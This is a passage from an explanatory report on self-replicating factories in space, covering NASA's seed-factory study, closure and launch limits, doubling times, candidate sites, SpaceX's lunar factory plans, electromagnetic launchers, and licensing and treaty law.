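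The team assumed that the seed would copy itself in one year, then estimated how much equipment it would need to make 100 tonnes in that time. The team's growth table also allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because the factory would stop at night. If each factory built only its own copy, the number of factories would therefore double every two calendar years. If all the factories worked together on each new one, each could start work sooner, and the number would grow about 2.7-fold per working year. On this faster schedule, output passes a million tonnes a year after 20 calendar years.

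### Closing the list of parts

NASA's team divided closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has to make its own materials and parts, power itself, and control all the work. Transformative AI would supply most of the information, and solar panels could supply the energy, which leaves matter as the main difficulty.

To design a factory that can make all its own parts, engineers would break every machine down into its components, add a machine for each component the factory could not make, and then do the same for the added machines. The list of parts stays finite as long as each part requires, on average, less than one new part. Industry on Earth meets this condition, since its factories are full of machines made by other machines. But the team conceded that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be, and this is still unknown.

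Raw materials are a separate problem, because a factory that uses many elements has to dig for the rarest of them. The team calculated how much soil from the lunar plains would supply all the elements in a kilogram of product.

| What the product contains | Elements | Soil per kilogram at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own factory design | 18 | 45 kg |
| Typical non-fuel materials that Americans used in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
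| Materials that US industry used in 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 kg |
| A human body | | 107,527 kg |

The three industrial mixes all pass 90 per cent closure with only 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, but the remainder can take far more soil and energy. Heating soil to 1,000 °C takes about one megajoule per kilogram, so a plant that heated all the soil for the 84-element mix would use about 3,000 megajoules per kilogram of product. If it delivered 10 watts per kilogram of its own mass, it would need more than nine years to copy itself. The team concluded that importing the last 5 to 10 per cent as "vitamin parts" might be cheaper.

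Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, puts the 1980 factory at only 80 per cent closure, so a fifth of every copy would still come from Earth. Full closure would require more kinds of machine, which would make the seed heavier.

### Starting smaller and working up

When a kilogram cost about $10,000 to put into low orbit, a 100-tonne seed looked hard to afford. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues modelled a way to begin with much less in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (2016). Their first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five diggers, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It draws 64 kilowatts and turns 20 kilograms of soil an hour into 4 kilograms of parts. That is 58 megajoules per kilogram of parts, near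 the bottom of the 50 to 200 range used for the power floor.

This first set of machines cannot copy itself. It builds a second generation of cruder machines from poor alloys, and Metzger and colleagues compare these to machines of the 1700s. Later generations gradually improve until they are modern again. Each generation spends two years building the next, and then most of its machines go out of use.

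| Generation | Mass for the same job, compared with the first | Who runs the robots | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | People on Earth | All |
| 2 and 2.5 | 2.5 | People on Earth | Nearly all |
| 3 | 1.5 | People on Earth, with trials of autonomy | 10 per cent |
| 4 | 1 | Robots under close supervision | 5 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | Robots under loose supervision | 1 per cent |
| 6 | 1 | Robots, almost alone | None |

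At full speed, the programme lands 41 tonnes in total and ends with up to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Growing from 7.7 to 40,000 tonnes in six two-year steps means about 12 doublings in 12 years, or about one a year. At half speed, the programme lands 12 tonnes and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots.

In the slower version, the stock stays around 100 tonnes while the factory becomes able to make more kinds of things, and it grows rapidly only after full closure. Metzger and colleagues call this point ignition. They take the similar mass of NASA's seed as a sign that about 100 tonnes is the right order of magnitude. Ignition requires that the factory make its own chips and that the robots need so little supervision that the workforce on Earth does not grow with them. If the factory never became able to make chips, shipments from Earth would grow exponentially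 along with the industry.

The results depend heavily on a few assumptions. If the Sun powered the site for 40 per cent of the month instead of 70, the industry would grow to less than a tenth of the size. The model's printers make half a kilogram of parts an hour, but commercial printers made only 0.10 to 0.15 when Metzger and colleagues wrote. At that speed, a generation might need ten years to build the next. They suggest printing moulds and casting the parts, which they expect could reach a kilogram an hour.

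If the robots worked three times more slowly, the programme would have to land 83 tonnes, or take six to eight years longer. If they worked three times faster, 12 tonnes would be enough even at full production. Metzger himself calls the modelling simplistic and says its purpose was to prompt a larger study.

### What capable AI would change in the model

Metzger and colleagues' schedule leaves decades for robots to become independent. They took their forecast from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots to learn about as well as mice by 2030 and to reason like humans by 2050. With transformative AI, robots could run the site from the first landing without many human operators, provided that factories on Earth had already produced robots with capable hands.

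AI and cheap launch together would also remove the reason for starting small. All 41 tonnes would take up less than half of one Starship's planned cargo. A planner could land a thousand tonnes of modern machines and skip the crude early generations, although the first local alloys would still be poor. The two-year steps are also an input to the model, and AI engineers would have no reason to keep to them.

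AI would do little to increase the hours of sunlight at a site. It could design faster printers and casting lines, but a heavier production line has more mass to copy, so the factory's copying speed would rise by less than its output.

### How closure decides whether launch capacity binds

A 100-tonne seed factory would need about 13 doublings to grow to one million tonnes, which would take 13 years at one doubling a year or 13 months at one a month. If 10 per cent of the final mass had to come from Earth, those 100,000 tonnes would take 1,000 flights delivering 100 tonnes each. Each delivery to the Moon would also need about nine refuelling launches, bringing the total to about 10,000 launches, or a full year's worth at the maximum launch rate worked out earlier.

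Half of those imports belong to the last doubling, because it adds half of the mass. With yearly doublings, rockets would have to land 50,000 tonnes in the final year, half of what the ceiling allows. With monthly doublings, they would have to land 50,000 tonnes in the final month, six times the ceiling. The largest stock that can still double on schedule is:

largest stock = tonnes landed during one doubling time / (1 − closure)

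With 100,000 tonnes landed on the Moon each year, the formula gives:

| Closure | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 500,000 tonnes | 42,000 tonnes |
| 90 per cent | 1 million tonnes | 83,000 tonnes |
| 99 per cent | 10 million tonnes | 830,000 tonnes |
| 99.9 per cent | 100 million tonnes | 8.3 million tonnes |

Beyond these sizes, the industry adds the same tonnage every year, no matter how fast its machines could work. At 90 per cent closure, that is a million tonnes. A factory with 99 per cent closure that doubled every year would therefore overtake one with 90 per cent closure that could double every month. If both started at 100 tonnes, it would do so after about 17 years.

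The gap matters even more for overtaking Earth. If panels made from lunar soil deliver 10 watts per kilogram and make up a fifth of the industry's mass, 20 terawatts requires about 10 billion tonnes of equipment. At 99.9 per cent closure, launches could support 100 million tonnes of growth a year, so building that much would take about a century. Overtaking Earth within a few decades would require either closure even nearer to 100 per cent or a much higher launch ceiling. Cutting imports tenfold would help as much as raising the ceiling tenfold, and may be easier because it does no damage to the ozone layer.

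### Parts and materials that are hard to make

Chips are the hardest part to make but among the easiest to ship. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms of the first 7.7-tonne set, or 5 per cent, and the bare chips would weigh far less than the boxes that hold them. A single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs more than 150 tonnes, which is more than the whole NASA seed. It would make sense to import chips for many doublings and build the boxes, wiring and circuit boards locally. Metzger and colleagues propose later making cruder chips on the Moon, with fewer transistors on each, which they expect to be good enough for mining machines.

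Precision bearings need hard steel shaped to within micrometres, and every robot joint has several. NASA's team counted them among its "vitamin parts", which a factory would import from Earth. Engineers could import only the balls and rollers and make the heavy housings locally, or use magnetic bearings in machines with power to spare.

Ordinary lubricating oils evaporate in a vacuum, and graphite stops being slippery without a little moisture. Spacecraft often use molybdenum disulphide instead. Lunar soil contains only about half a part per million of molybdenum, so a kilogram of molybdenum would take about 1,900 tonnes of soil, though a machine needs very little lubricant.

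Carbon and nitrogen are a bigger problem because a factory uses them in bulk, in steel, plastics, seals and process chemicals. Soil from the lunar plains contains about 104 parts per million of carbon and 95 of nitrogen, so a kilogram of carbon would take at least 9.6 tonnes of soil. Baking that soil at 1,000 °C without reusing any heat would take 9,600 megajoules, whereas landing a kilogram from Earth would use about 5,500 megajoules of methane. Shipping carbon from Earth could therefore take less energy than extracting it from dry soil, but it would use paid launch capacity, while sunlight on the Moon is free.

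The polar ice is a better source, since it seems to contain carbon and nitrogen compounds as well as water. Metzger and colleagues plan to make plastics and rubber from it, but consider it too limited for long growth and want to move the industry to the asteroid belt, where there is far more of everything. Engineers could also design around the scarce elements. The 1980 factory uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt, which avoids both copper and plastic. On the same principle, Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues that even Magnox nuclear reactors, an old British type, could feasibly be built from lunar resources. He regards self-replication as a near-term technology.

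Self-copying factories could instead start on a metal-rich asteroid. In an essay on the website Centauri Dreams, Tolley describes a plan by the company SpaceFab to send a one-tonne craft that would collect iron and nickel with magnets, melt them by induction and make many of its own tools there. He expects advanced chips to limit such craft at first.

### What machines have copied so far

Von Neumann warned that self-copying becomes trivial if the parts are complicated enough. The NASA team's example was a robot that reproduces by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. Most demonstrations so far are closer to that example than to a factory that starts from soil.

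*Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent work, from Columbia University. Each robot consisted of identical modules, each with a battery, a small computer, two motorised joints and docking magnets. A five-module robot crawled to five loose modules and picked them up one by one. The new modules folded into a second robot, which broke away and moved separately. A three-module robot also copied itself. But the robots made none of their parts, a person steered every step, each design succeeded in a single reported demonstration, and nobody tested whether the copies could copy themselves.

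Earlier prototypes also assembled prepared parts. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) describes two that researchers built from LEGO kits. People controlled the first remotely, and the second did many steps by itself. They were early hardware for a concept that also included a materials plant, solar panels and a rail gun. *Mechanical Self-replication* (Lano, 2024) presents a system with separate machines for sorting, copying and building, but only in simulation.

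Metzger quotes an account of a factory owned by the Japanese company Fanuc in which robots build about 50 robots a day and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. *Artificial life* (2021), a review of self-replicating systems, describes factories where robots build robots as science fiction. The disagreement is mostly about closure, meaning whether a factory can make everything it needs to copy itself. A robot plant on Earth relies on outside suppliers for its materials and many of its components. Fanuc's plant is therefore good evidence that robots can handle assembly, but almost no evidence that a factory could copy itself from ore.

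### Why doubling could be slow off Earth

The short doubling times in these designs are largely assumptions. NASA's team chose one year, and Metzger and colleagues chose two-year steps. Binder's estimate of about one year for a fully automated economy on Earth uses real data, but it covers 402 industries that already supply one another. A lunar factory would have far fewer industries, worse alloys and no nearby supplier for a missing part. It could copy itself only as fast as it could make its slowest part, even if it made everything else in a week.

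Wear would slow growth further:

net growth rate = growth rate without wear − share of equipment that wears out each year

A factory that doubled every year without wear would have a growth rate of 0.69 a year, and wear would subtract from that rate. If a fifth of its equipment wore out each year, it would double every 1.4 years. If half did, because dust ruined machines within about two years, it would double every 3.6 years. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Metzger warns that his model may be far too simplistic if hardware fails with no people there to repair it. Capable robots would reduce that problem, though they would wear out too.

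Every new plant also takes time to start working. By Binder's formula for lags, a half-year wait would lengthen a one-year doubling time to 1.3 years, and a three-year wait to 2.4. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, allows three years to bring a plant making 100 tonnes a year up to full output. Over ten years, this plant cuts deliveries from Earth from 1,000 tonnes to 419. Turyshev, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thinks pilot plants are credible within 10 to 20 years, but that an industry able to renew most of its own equipment would take further decades. His dates are for a programme run at roughly today's pace. Transformative AI should greatly shorten the design work, but it would do less to reduce wear on equipment.

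Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, which is part of the reason some people hope for much faster copying. But living things consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and the Moon's dry soil has very little of these except oxygen. That is why the human body does so poorly in NASA's table. Small, fast-copying machines would have to use silicon, aluminium and iron, and nobody has designed one.

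An early lunar factory doubling every one to three years seems a reasonable guess. Doubling in one year would require good sunlight, durable machines and closure of 90 per cent or more. No worked-out off-world design supports doubling every month, and if the solar panels are made from lunar soil, power needs alone make the minimum doubling time longer than that.

At one to three years per doubling, a 100-tonne seed would take 13 to 40 years to reach a million tonnes, and a 10,000-tonne seed would take 7 to 20 years. Delivering the larger seed would take 100 landings and about 1,000 launches. That is a tenth of one year's launches at the ceiling, or almost seven years of launches at the 146 flights a year on the current approval path.

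## The Moon, near-Earth asteroids or Mercury as the first target

A self-replicating factory needs ore, power and spare parts, and no single place near Earth has plenty of all three. Most designers have chosen the Moon because cargo reaches it in days. An industry meant to outgrow Earth's might do better elsewhere, because local ore limits closure (the share of its own parts it can make) and local sunlight limits how fast it can double. The table gives approximate figures.

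| | Moon | Near-Earth asteroids | Mercury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful elements | Oxygen, silicon, aluminium, iron | Water and carbon in some, nickel-iron in others | Oxygen, silicon, magnesium, sulphur |
| Gravity (Earth = 1) | 0.17 | 0.001 or less | 0.38 |
| Average sunlight, watts per square metre | 430 at the equator, 1,100 on the best polar ridges | 1,360 on panels flying alongside | 2,900 at the equator |
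| Hottest ground | 120 °C | About 100 °C | 430 °C |
| Total mass in tonnes | 7 × 10¹⁹ | A few times 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Time to deliver a spare part | Days | Months, and often only in certain years | 3.5 months or more |

### The Moon: close, but short of carbon

Engineers could test an improved digger on the Moon about every three months, and lunar soil is the only off-world ore of which astronauts have brought back hundreds of kilograms. A lunar plant could also sell oxygen to nearby customers, such as NASA's landers or spacecraft leaving Earth orbit.

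The Moon's main drawback is that its dry soil contains only about 0.01 per cent each of carbon and nitrogen, and nobody knows how much more the polar ice could supply. If carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen made up 1 per cent of new equipment and all came from Earth, closure could not exceed 99 per cent, and launch capacity would eventually limit growth.

Sunlight would become a limit later. Panels that are 10 per cent efficient would average about 43 watts per square metre at the Moon's equator, so generating 20 terawatts would take an area slightly larger than Sweden. Panels over the whole Moon would deliver about 1,300 terawatts, far more than Earth uses today but less than the 2,000 terawatts it would need if its energy use grew a hundredfold.

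### Asteroids: rich, but small and scattered

Some asteroids are rich in carbon and water, which are scarce on the Moon. The samples that OSIRIS-REx brought back from Bennu are nearly 5 per cent carbon, about 450 times the concentration in lunar soil, and their clay holds water. Other asteroids contain grains of nickel-iron, which would save most of the energy that a lunar plant would use to separate metal from oxygen. Solar panels flying beside an asteroid would have constant sunlight, and products could escape its weak gravity with a small push.

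But many of the asteroids that are easiest to reach are tiny. Kamo'oalewa, the 20-metre asteroid that Tianwen-2 is studying, would weigh about 11,000 tonnes if it were as dense as ordinary rock. A 100-tonne seed would use all of it in fewer than seven doublings. The 10 billion tonnes of equipment in the earlier 20-terawatt example would use up an asteroid about two kilometres across. Several hundred near-Earth asteroids are at least a kilometre wide, but few of them are easy to reach. A factory that outgrew a small asteroid would have to send a seed to another one, and might have to wait years for the two to line up.

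In the early years, asteroids might be more useful as a source of carbon for the Moon. A 10,000-tonne asteroid with Bennu's composition would contain about 470 tonnes of carbon, enough for 47,000 tonnes of equipment that was 1 per cent carbon.

### Mercury: strong sunlight, but hot and hard to reach

Mercury intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly as much as Earth does. Covering its whole surface with 10 per cent efficient panels would deliver about 10,000 terawatts, after allowing for the output lost to heat. It has more than four times the Moon's mass. MESSENGER found signs of a few per cent graphite in the darkest parts of the surface, and of ice in craters near the poles, so Mercury may be short of fewer elements than the Moon is. Iron, however, makes up only a couple of per cent of the surface rock, because most of Mercury's iron is in a core that starts hundreds of kilometres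 down. Builders would have to rely on aluminium and magnesium instead.

No spacecraft has ever made a controlled landing on Mercury. Landing 100 tonnes there would take about 150 Starship flights, compared with ten for the Moon, and each new version of a machine would take months to arrive. At noon the ground gives off about 14,000 watts of heat per square metre, more than 20 times what a radiator at 60 °C can shed. A flat solar panel that reaches 65 °C near Earth would reach about 270 °C at Mercury, above the 215 °C at which engineers have validated BepiColombo's cells.

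A factory could avoid much of the heat near Mercury's poles. The planet's axis hardly tilts, so some crater floors never get sunlight, while nearby high ground gets a lot. Mercury also turns so slowly that the line between day and night crosses the equator at about 3.6 kilometres per hour. Machines there could stay in twilight by moving at walking pace, though nobody has designed a mine that works this way.

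Mars and the main asteroid belt have better ore but weaker sunlight. Mars has plenty of ice, and carbon dioxide and nitrogen in its air, which makes it the best place for a town, but it gets only about 43 per cent as much sunlight as the Moon. The belt has about ten thousand times the mass of the near-Earth asteroids, but its sunlight is about a seventh as strong as the Moon's and a fiftieth as strong as Mercury's. Both would suit an industry with a power source other than sunlight.

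### How the order of targets changes the dates

The Moon is the best place to start extracting material, because engineers could correct their mistakes there soonest. How soon space industry overtakes Earth's depends mainly on its doubling time, which favours places with more sunlight.

The next table gives the years from the first shipment, rounded to whole years. It uses invented doubling times of two years on the Moon, 18 months at asteroids and one year on Mercury. Industry builds most of its own growth once it reaches 10 megawatts, and 21 more doublings bring it to 20 terawatts. Learning to mine and build takes four years on the Moon, and longer elsewhere because the ten rounds of hardware described earlier would take 3.5 years longer on Mercury and 4.5 years longer at asteroids.

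| Sequence | First extraction | Mostly self-built growth | Overtaking Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon only | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 46 |
| Asteroids only | Year 4 | Year 9 | Year 40 |
| Mercury only | Year 3 | Year 8 | Year 29 |
| Moon, then Mercury | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 27 |

In the last row, experience on the Moon cuts the rounds of hardware needed on Mercury from ten to four, so growth on Mercury starts in year 6. Starting on the Moon brings first extraction forward by a year and overtaking by two. Staying on the Moon to build a larger seed for Mercury would waste time, since each doubling there would take two years and save only one year. A planner with plenty of rockets would send test machines to the Moon and Mercury at once.

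Mercury's advantage depends on whether power limits growth. If gearboxes or worn-out diggers limit it instead, factories there might also double only every two years, and going to Mercury after the Moon would delay overtaking to year 48. Nobody will know which limit applies until a lunar factory has run for a while, so a forecast of fast growth on Mercury relies on untested assumptions about both the factory and the planet.

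The Moon could remain the main site if its factories launched their products into space, where there is constant sunlight and plenty of room. SpaceX says it intends to do this.

### SpaceX's lunar factories

For most of its history SpaceX aimed at Mars. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) reports that Musk had until recently planned to send five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and people in 2028. In February 2026 he wrote that the company had shifted its focus to building a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, whereas one on Mars would take more than 20. He explained that launches to the Moon could be only ten days apart, so engineers could improve their designs faster. He still expects to start on a Mars city in about five to seven years. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that one condition of a billion-share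 award to him is a Mars colony of a million people.

SpaceX's lunar factories would make satellites that carry AI chips. *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company's filings describe extracting aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar soil, while chips and some other materials would come from Earth. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended filing for its share offering, says that such factories could make millions of satellites. It also defines a "lunar mass driver", an electromagnetic launcher the company intends to build on the Moon. On the August earnings call (SpaceX, 2026), Musk said that robots would build the factories, which would make solar panels and radiators.

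| Part of the plan | SpaceX's stated aim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch from Earth | Over 1 million tonnes a year, perhaps 10 million | Four Starship flights in 2026, two of them to orbit |
| Refuelling in orbit | Routine, to land heavy cargo on the Moon | None |
| Landing | An uncrewed cargo flight, then people in 2028 | No Starship has flown to the Moon |
| Making metal and silicon | From lunar soil | Other organisations' work on Earth |
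| Chips | 1 terawatt a year in the long run, from a project with Tesla and Intel | No specific project agreed when SpaceX filed |
| Launcher | On the lunar surface | Other groups' prototypes on Earth |

The filing is much more cautious than Musk. It says that manufacturing on the Moon does not exist today, and that the timeline for a lunar economy may be "difficult or impossible to determine". On the August call, SpaceX named Starship, Starlink satellites and AI computing as its three spending priorities, but not lunar factories. Of the $18.4 billion it invested in the second quarter, about $15.8 billion went to AI computing. eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (2026) notes that the company has given no investment figure or timeline for the robots. For now, the lunar plan benefits most from spending on Starship, which SpaceX needs anyway.

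### How an electromagnetic launcher works

An electromagnetic launcher is a long electric motor laid out flat. The payload rides in a carrier, often called a bucket, that contains a magnet or a conducting loop. A control system switches on each coil along the track as the bucket approaches, so that the coil pulls the bucket forward. As the bucket passes, the system either cuts the current or reverses it so that the coil pushes. Magnetic forces also keep the bucket from touching the track. At the end of the track, the bucket releases the payload, brakes, returns some of its energy to the power supply and goes back for the next load.

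Two formulas give the size of the track and the energy:

track length = speed² / (2 × acceleration)

energy per kilogram = speed² / 2

Escaping from the Moon takes a speed of about 2.4 kilometres per second, or 2.8 megajoules per kilogram. A slower payload without an engine would return to the surface. Because there is no air to slow the payload, a launch track can be almost level, provided no mountain blocks its path.

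| Acceleration | Track length | Duration of launch | Peak power for a one-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times Earth's gravity | 29 km | 24 seconds | 0.23 GW |
| 100 times | 2.9 km | 2.4 seconds | 2.3 GW |
| 1,000 times | 290 m | 0.24 seconds | 23 GW |

Launching a million tonnes a year means one tonne every 32 seconds. If the launcher converted 70 per cent of its electricity into the payload's motion, it would need about 130 megawatts on average. Making a million tonnes of equipment a year at 50 megajoules per kilogram would take about 1,600 megawatts, so launching it would add about 8 per cent to the power needed.

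Delivering the energy in short bursts is harder. Each one-tonne shot would draw about 4 gigajoules. The flywheel generators that launch aircraft from the newest American carrier hold roughly 3 kilojoules per kilogram, and at that density the storage for a 2.9-kilometre track would weigh about 1,300 tonnes. A 29-kilometre track would need less than half as much storage, because the power plant could feed it during most of each launch. It would also accelerate finished satellites more gently. But building ten times as much track is a project for an industry that can already make its own coils and cables.

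A launcher would also save carbon. A methane-fuelled rocket leaving the Moon burns about a tonne of propellant, including about 165 kilograms of carbon, for each tonne of ship and cargo. Extracting that much carbon from dry lunar soil would mean processing about 1,600 tonnes of soil.

*SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) compares mass drivers to rail guns. The US Navy's experimental rail gun fired a shell of roughly 10 kilograms at about 2.5 kilometres per second, but the shell slid between rails that wore out quickly. The physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed lunar mass drivers in the 1970s, and he and colleagues at MIT built a small working model that had no sliding contacts. No electromagnetic launcher has accelerated a one-tonne payload to the rail gun's speed.

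### Whether the numbers fit together

The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* quotes Musk's estimate that lunar factories and a launcher could put 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year. SpaceX's filing mentions only "terawatt-scale" growth, which is hundreds of times less. The filing assumes satellites with just over 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, so Musk's estimate would require making 5 to 10 billion tonnes of satellites a year. The world now makes nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel a year. At 50 megajoules per kilogram, making the satellites would take 8 to 16 terawatts, and the upper figure is close to humanity's present energy use. The satellites would also need 500 to 1,000 times as many chips as SpaceX's long-term target.

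Imported parts set a tighter limit, because low closure would hold back satellite-making just as it holds back a factory that copies itself. Launching a million tonnes a year from Earth to orbit would deliver 100 gigawatts of finished satellites. The same flights could instead land 100,000 tonnes of parts on the Moon. If 10 per cent of each satellite came from Earth, those parts would be enough for a million tonnes of satellites a year, no more than rockets could have launched directly. The lunar route therefore produces more only if factories on the Moon make over 90 per cent of each satellite, and this ignores the mass of the factories. At 99 per cent, it would yield a terawatt of satellites a year, which matches the filing's wording.

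Reaching 500 terawatts with the same number of flights would allow only 20 grams from Earth per tonne of satellite, but the bare processor chips for each tonne's 100 kilowatts weigh about 200 grams. SpaceX would need either chip factories on the Moon or ten times as many flights, enough to launch the 10 million tonnes a year that Musk mentions as an eventual goal.

Several outsiders think the plan is sound in principle but its dates are too early. Jim Cantrell, a former SpaceX executive who now runs Phantom Space, told Gerut that it was "pure insanity" but that lunar factories were feasible. He thinks they would need nuclear power to get through the two-week night, and he doubts he will live to see them. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer, said Musk is usually off by a few years. Both men run space companies, so neither is disinterested.

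Lunar factories could get around the limit on how much rockets can lift from Earth, which is a better reason to build them than saving fuel. Patrick Suermann, a construction scientist quoted in Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, says they would make economic sense because fuel is the most expensive part of a launch, but a full load of propellant for Starship costs about a million dollars, or $10 per kilogram of cargo.

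Robert Zubrin, a longtime advocate of settling Mars, calls the plan a huge mistake and argues that the Moon lacks the resources for a self-sustaining city. He is right that the Moon is short of carbon and nitrogen, though a satellite factory would need far less of either than a city would. He also doubts that computing in orbit can compete with data centres on the ground. If he is right, SpaceX would lose its main reason to build the factories.

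SpaceX's record on the Moon supports the doubts about dates. In 2021 NASA gave the company a $2.9 billion contract for a lander, with a landing planned for 2024. By early 2026 the planned landing had slipped four years, to 2028. A lunar city growing mostly from local material by 2036 would be surprising unless transformative AI arrived first and supplied the engineers and robots that the plan assumes.

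### Government bases

Governments have chosen the Moon too, and their plans have firmer dates than SpaceX's. The Space Review reports that a White House order of December 2025 calls for a landing by 2028 and for work on a permanent outpost to begin by 2030. Scientific American reports that the base, which a reactor will power, is due to be completed in 2032. According to Gerut, NASA has committed $20 billion to the base over seven years, or about $2.9 billion a year, which is less than a sixth of what SpaceX invested in a single quarter.

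China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 and, with Russia, to finish a basic base near the lunar south pole by about 2035. Chinese scientists have proposed a roadmap for lunar resources that does not reach full-scale extraction until 2050.

Neither base would be an industry, and the 20-kilowatt reactor that NASA wants first could run only a very small factory. But if transformative AI arrived in the 2030s, the bases could already have landing pads, power lines and years of data on dust and cold. Astronauts could also repair early mining machines there, and each repair would save a three-month wait for a replacement from Earth.

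## Law, planetary protection and politics as sources of delay

A company that wants to mine the Moon needs a launch licence and radio frequencies, plus a nuclear approval if it sends a reactor. Its government is also responsible for what the company does there. Applicants can do most of the paperwork while engineers build the equipment, so a permit delays a programme only if finished equipment has to wait for it.

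### Launch licences

The FAA licenses commercial launches in the United States, and the environmental review has usually been the slowest part of licensing. The table shows how long Starship's reviews took from the publication of a draft to the decision. Most of the Texas dates come from the FAA's *Archive of SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project*, the July 2024 draft from Texas Public Radio (2024), and the Florida decision from Hilotin's *Fully reusable rockets*.

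| What SpaceX asked for | Draft | Decision | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Starship flights from Texas | September 2021 | June 2022 | 9 months |
| 25 launches a year from Texas | July 2024 | April 2025 | 9 months |
| 44 launches a year from Florida | August 2025 | January 2026 | 6 months |
| New flight paths and returns to Texas | September 2025 | February 2026 | 5 months |
| More landing areas and another return path | July 2026 | August 2026 | 7 weeks |

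The quickest review covered one of the smallest changes. Work on a review also starts well before the draft appears. The FAA announced the Florida review in May 2024, 20 months before its decision.

The reviews have delayed launches by much less time than they took to complete. The 2022 decision did not delay SpaceX, because the first Starship was not ready to fly until 2023. Two later flights were each delayed about ten weeks. Musk said the second Starship was ready in early September 2023, and it flew on 18 November, three days after the FAA signed the last environmental document. SpaceX said the fifth was ready in early August 2024, and it flew on 13 October, a day after the FAA signed the last document for that flight. In May 2023, environmental groups sued the FAA over the first approval, but Starship flew nine more times before a judge ruled for the agency in September 2025.

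A large increase in flights takes longer to approve. In October 2026 the FAA began a full study of SpaceX's request for more launches from Texas. The Vanguard USA describes the request as 100 launches a year at first and 456 later. If the study takes as long as the one for Florida, the decision will come in mid-2028. Approval for 10,000 flights a year would require many such studies, though the agency could run them at the same time.

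The US government is trying to shorten these delays. The White House's *National Space Transportation Policy* (2026) orders launch ranges to be able to handle more than 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. In July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive the requirements of 13 environmental and heritage laws in its licensing, including the law that requires the reviews in the table. The California Attorney General (2026) objected that this exceeds the agency's authority. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group, argued that Congress never meant to exempt all commercial launches from entire laws. If a court agreed, the old reviews would return, and a reasonable guess for the wait would be ten weeks for each new type of flight. Mondaq's *All Systems Go* notes that even if the waiver survived, a launch site might still need other federal, state and local approvals.

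The FAA's forecasts of how many flights it should prepare for differ widely. In *LIFTOFF* (2026), its July announcement, it forecast 507 operations in 2036. By November, it expected 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035, according to AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules*. SpaceX's target of 10,000 launches by 2030 would require about 20,000 operations, since every Ship also has to return.

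AI could write an environmental study in days, but opponents could use AI to write objections just as quickly. Public comment periods and court hearings would then account for most of the delay, and governments can shorten both.

### Radio, reactors and exports

Radio licensing should usually cause no delay, and at most a delay of months. Governments register satellite frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. An operator normally has seven years from filing to start using its frequencies, so it can file long before it has a spacecraft. Countries will discuss frequencies for use on the Moon at a conference in 2027, and the next conference will probably be about four years later. A state that missed both conferences could still transmit if it didn't interfere with registered users.

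American regulators have also begun to review space projects more narrowly. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) describes how the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio use, approved a test satellite that will reflect sunlight onto Earth. The commission declined to rule on objections about astronomy and wildlife because its job was to consider radio use and orbital debris.

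Reactors need a separate safety review. Under a 2019 presidential order, the head of the agency sponsoring a mission can usually approve a reactor that uses low-enriched uranium, but one that uses highly enriched uranium needs the president's approval. Reviews for nuclear-powered spacecraft have taken years. NASA finished its environmental study of the plutonium-powered Perseverance rover in 2014 and launched it in 2020, though engineers were building the rover for most of that time. Reactors are safer to launch than plutonium because uranium fuel is only mildly radioactive until the reactor runs. A solar-powered factory would not need this review.

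Export controls have been slower to change than launch rules. According to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, an American effort to reform them began in 2019, stalled, restarted in 2023 and produced draft rules in 2024 that industry criticised. The August 2026 policy gave officials 120 days to update the controls. The delay matters to companies that want foreign partners or customers, but it would hardly slow the few countries that make their own rockets, robots and chips.

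### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The main international law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia, China and more than 100 other countries have joined. Article II forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers mining. The American view is that ore is like fish from the high seas, which belong to the crew that catches them even though nobody owns the water. Critics reply that ore does not replenish itself, and that a plant that stood on the best polar ridge for decades would in effect occupy it. Mining could start while lawyers were still arguing about this.

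Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. The United States has not settled which agency should do this for mining. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Space Dominance*, the Office of Space Commerce asked companies in August 2026 to volunteer for a trial of a faster process. The lack of a designated agency need not cause a long delay. In 2016 Moon Express, which also had no clear agency to apply to, got approval for a lunar landing in under four months, though it never launched.

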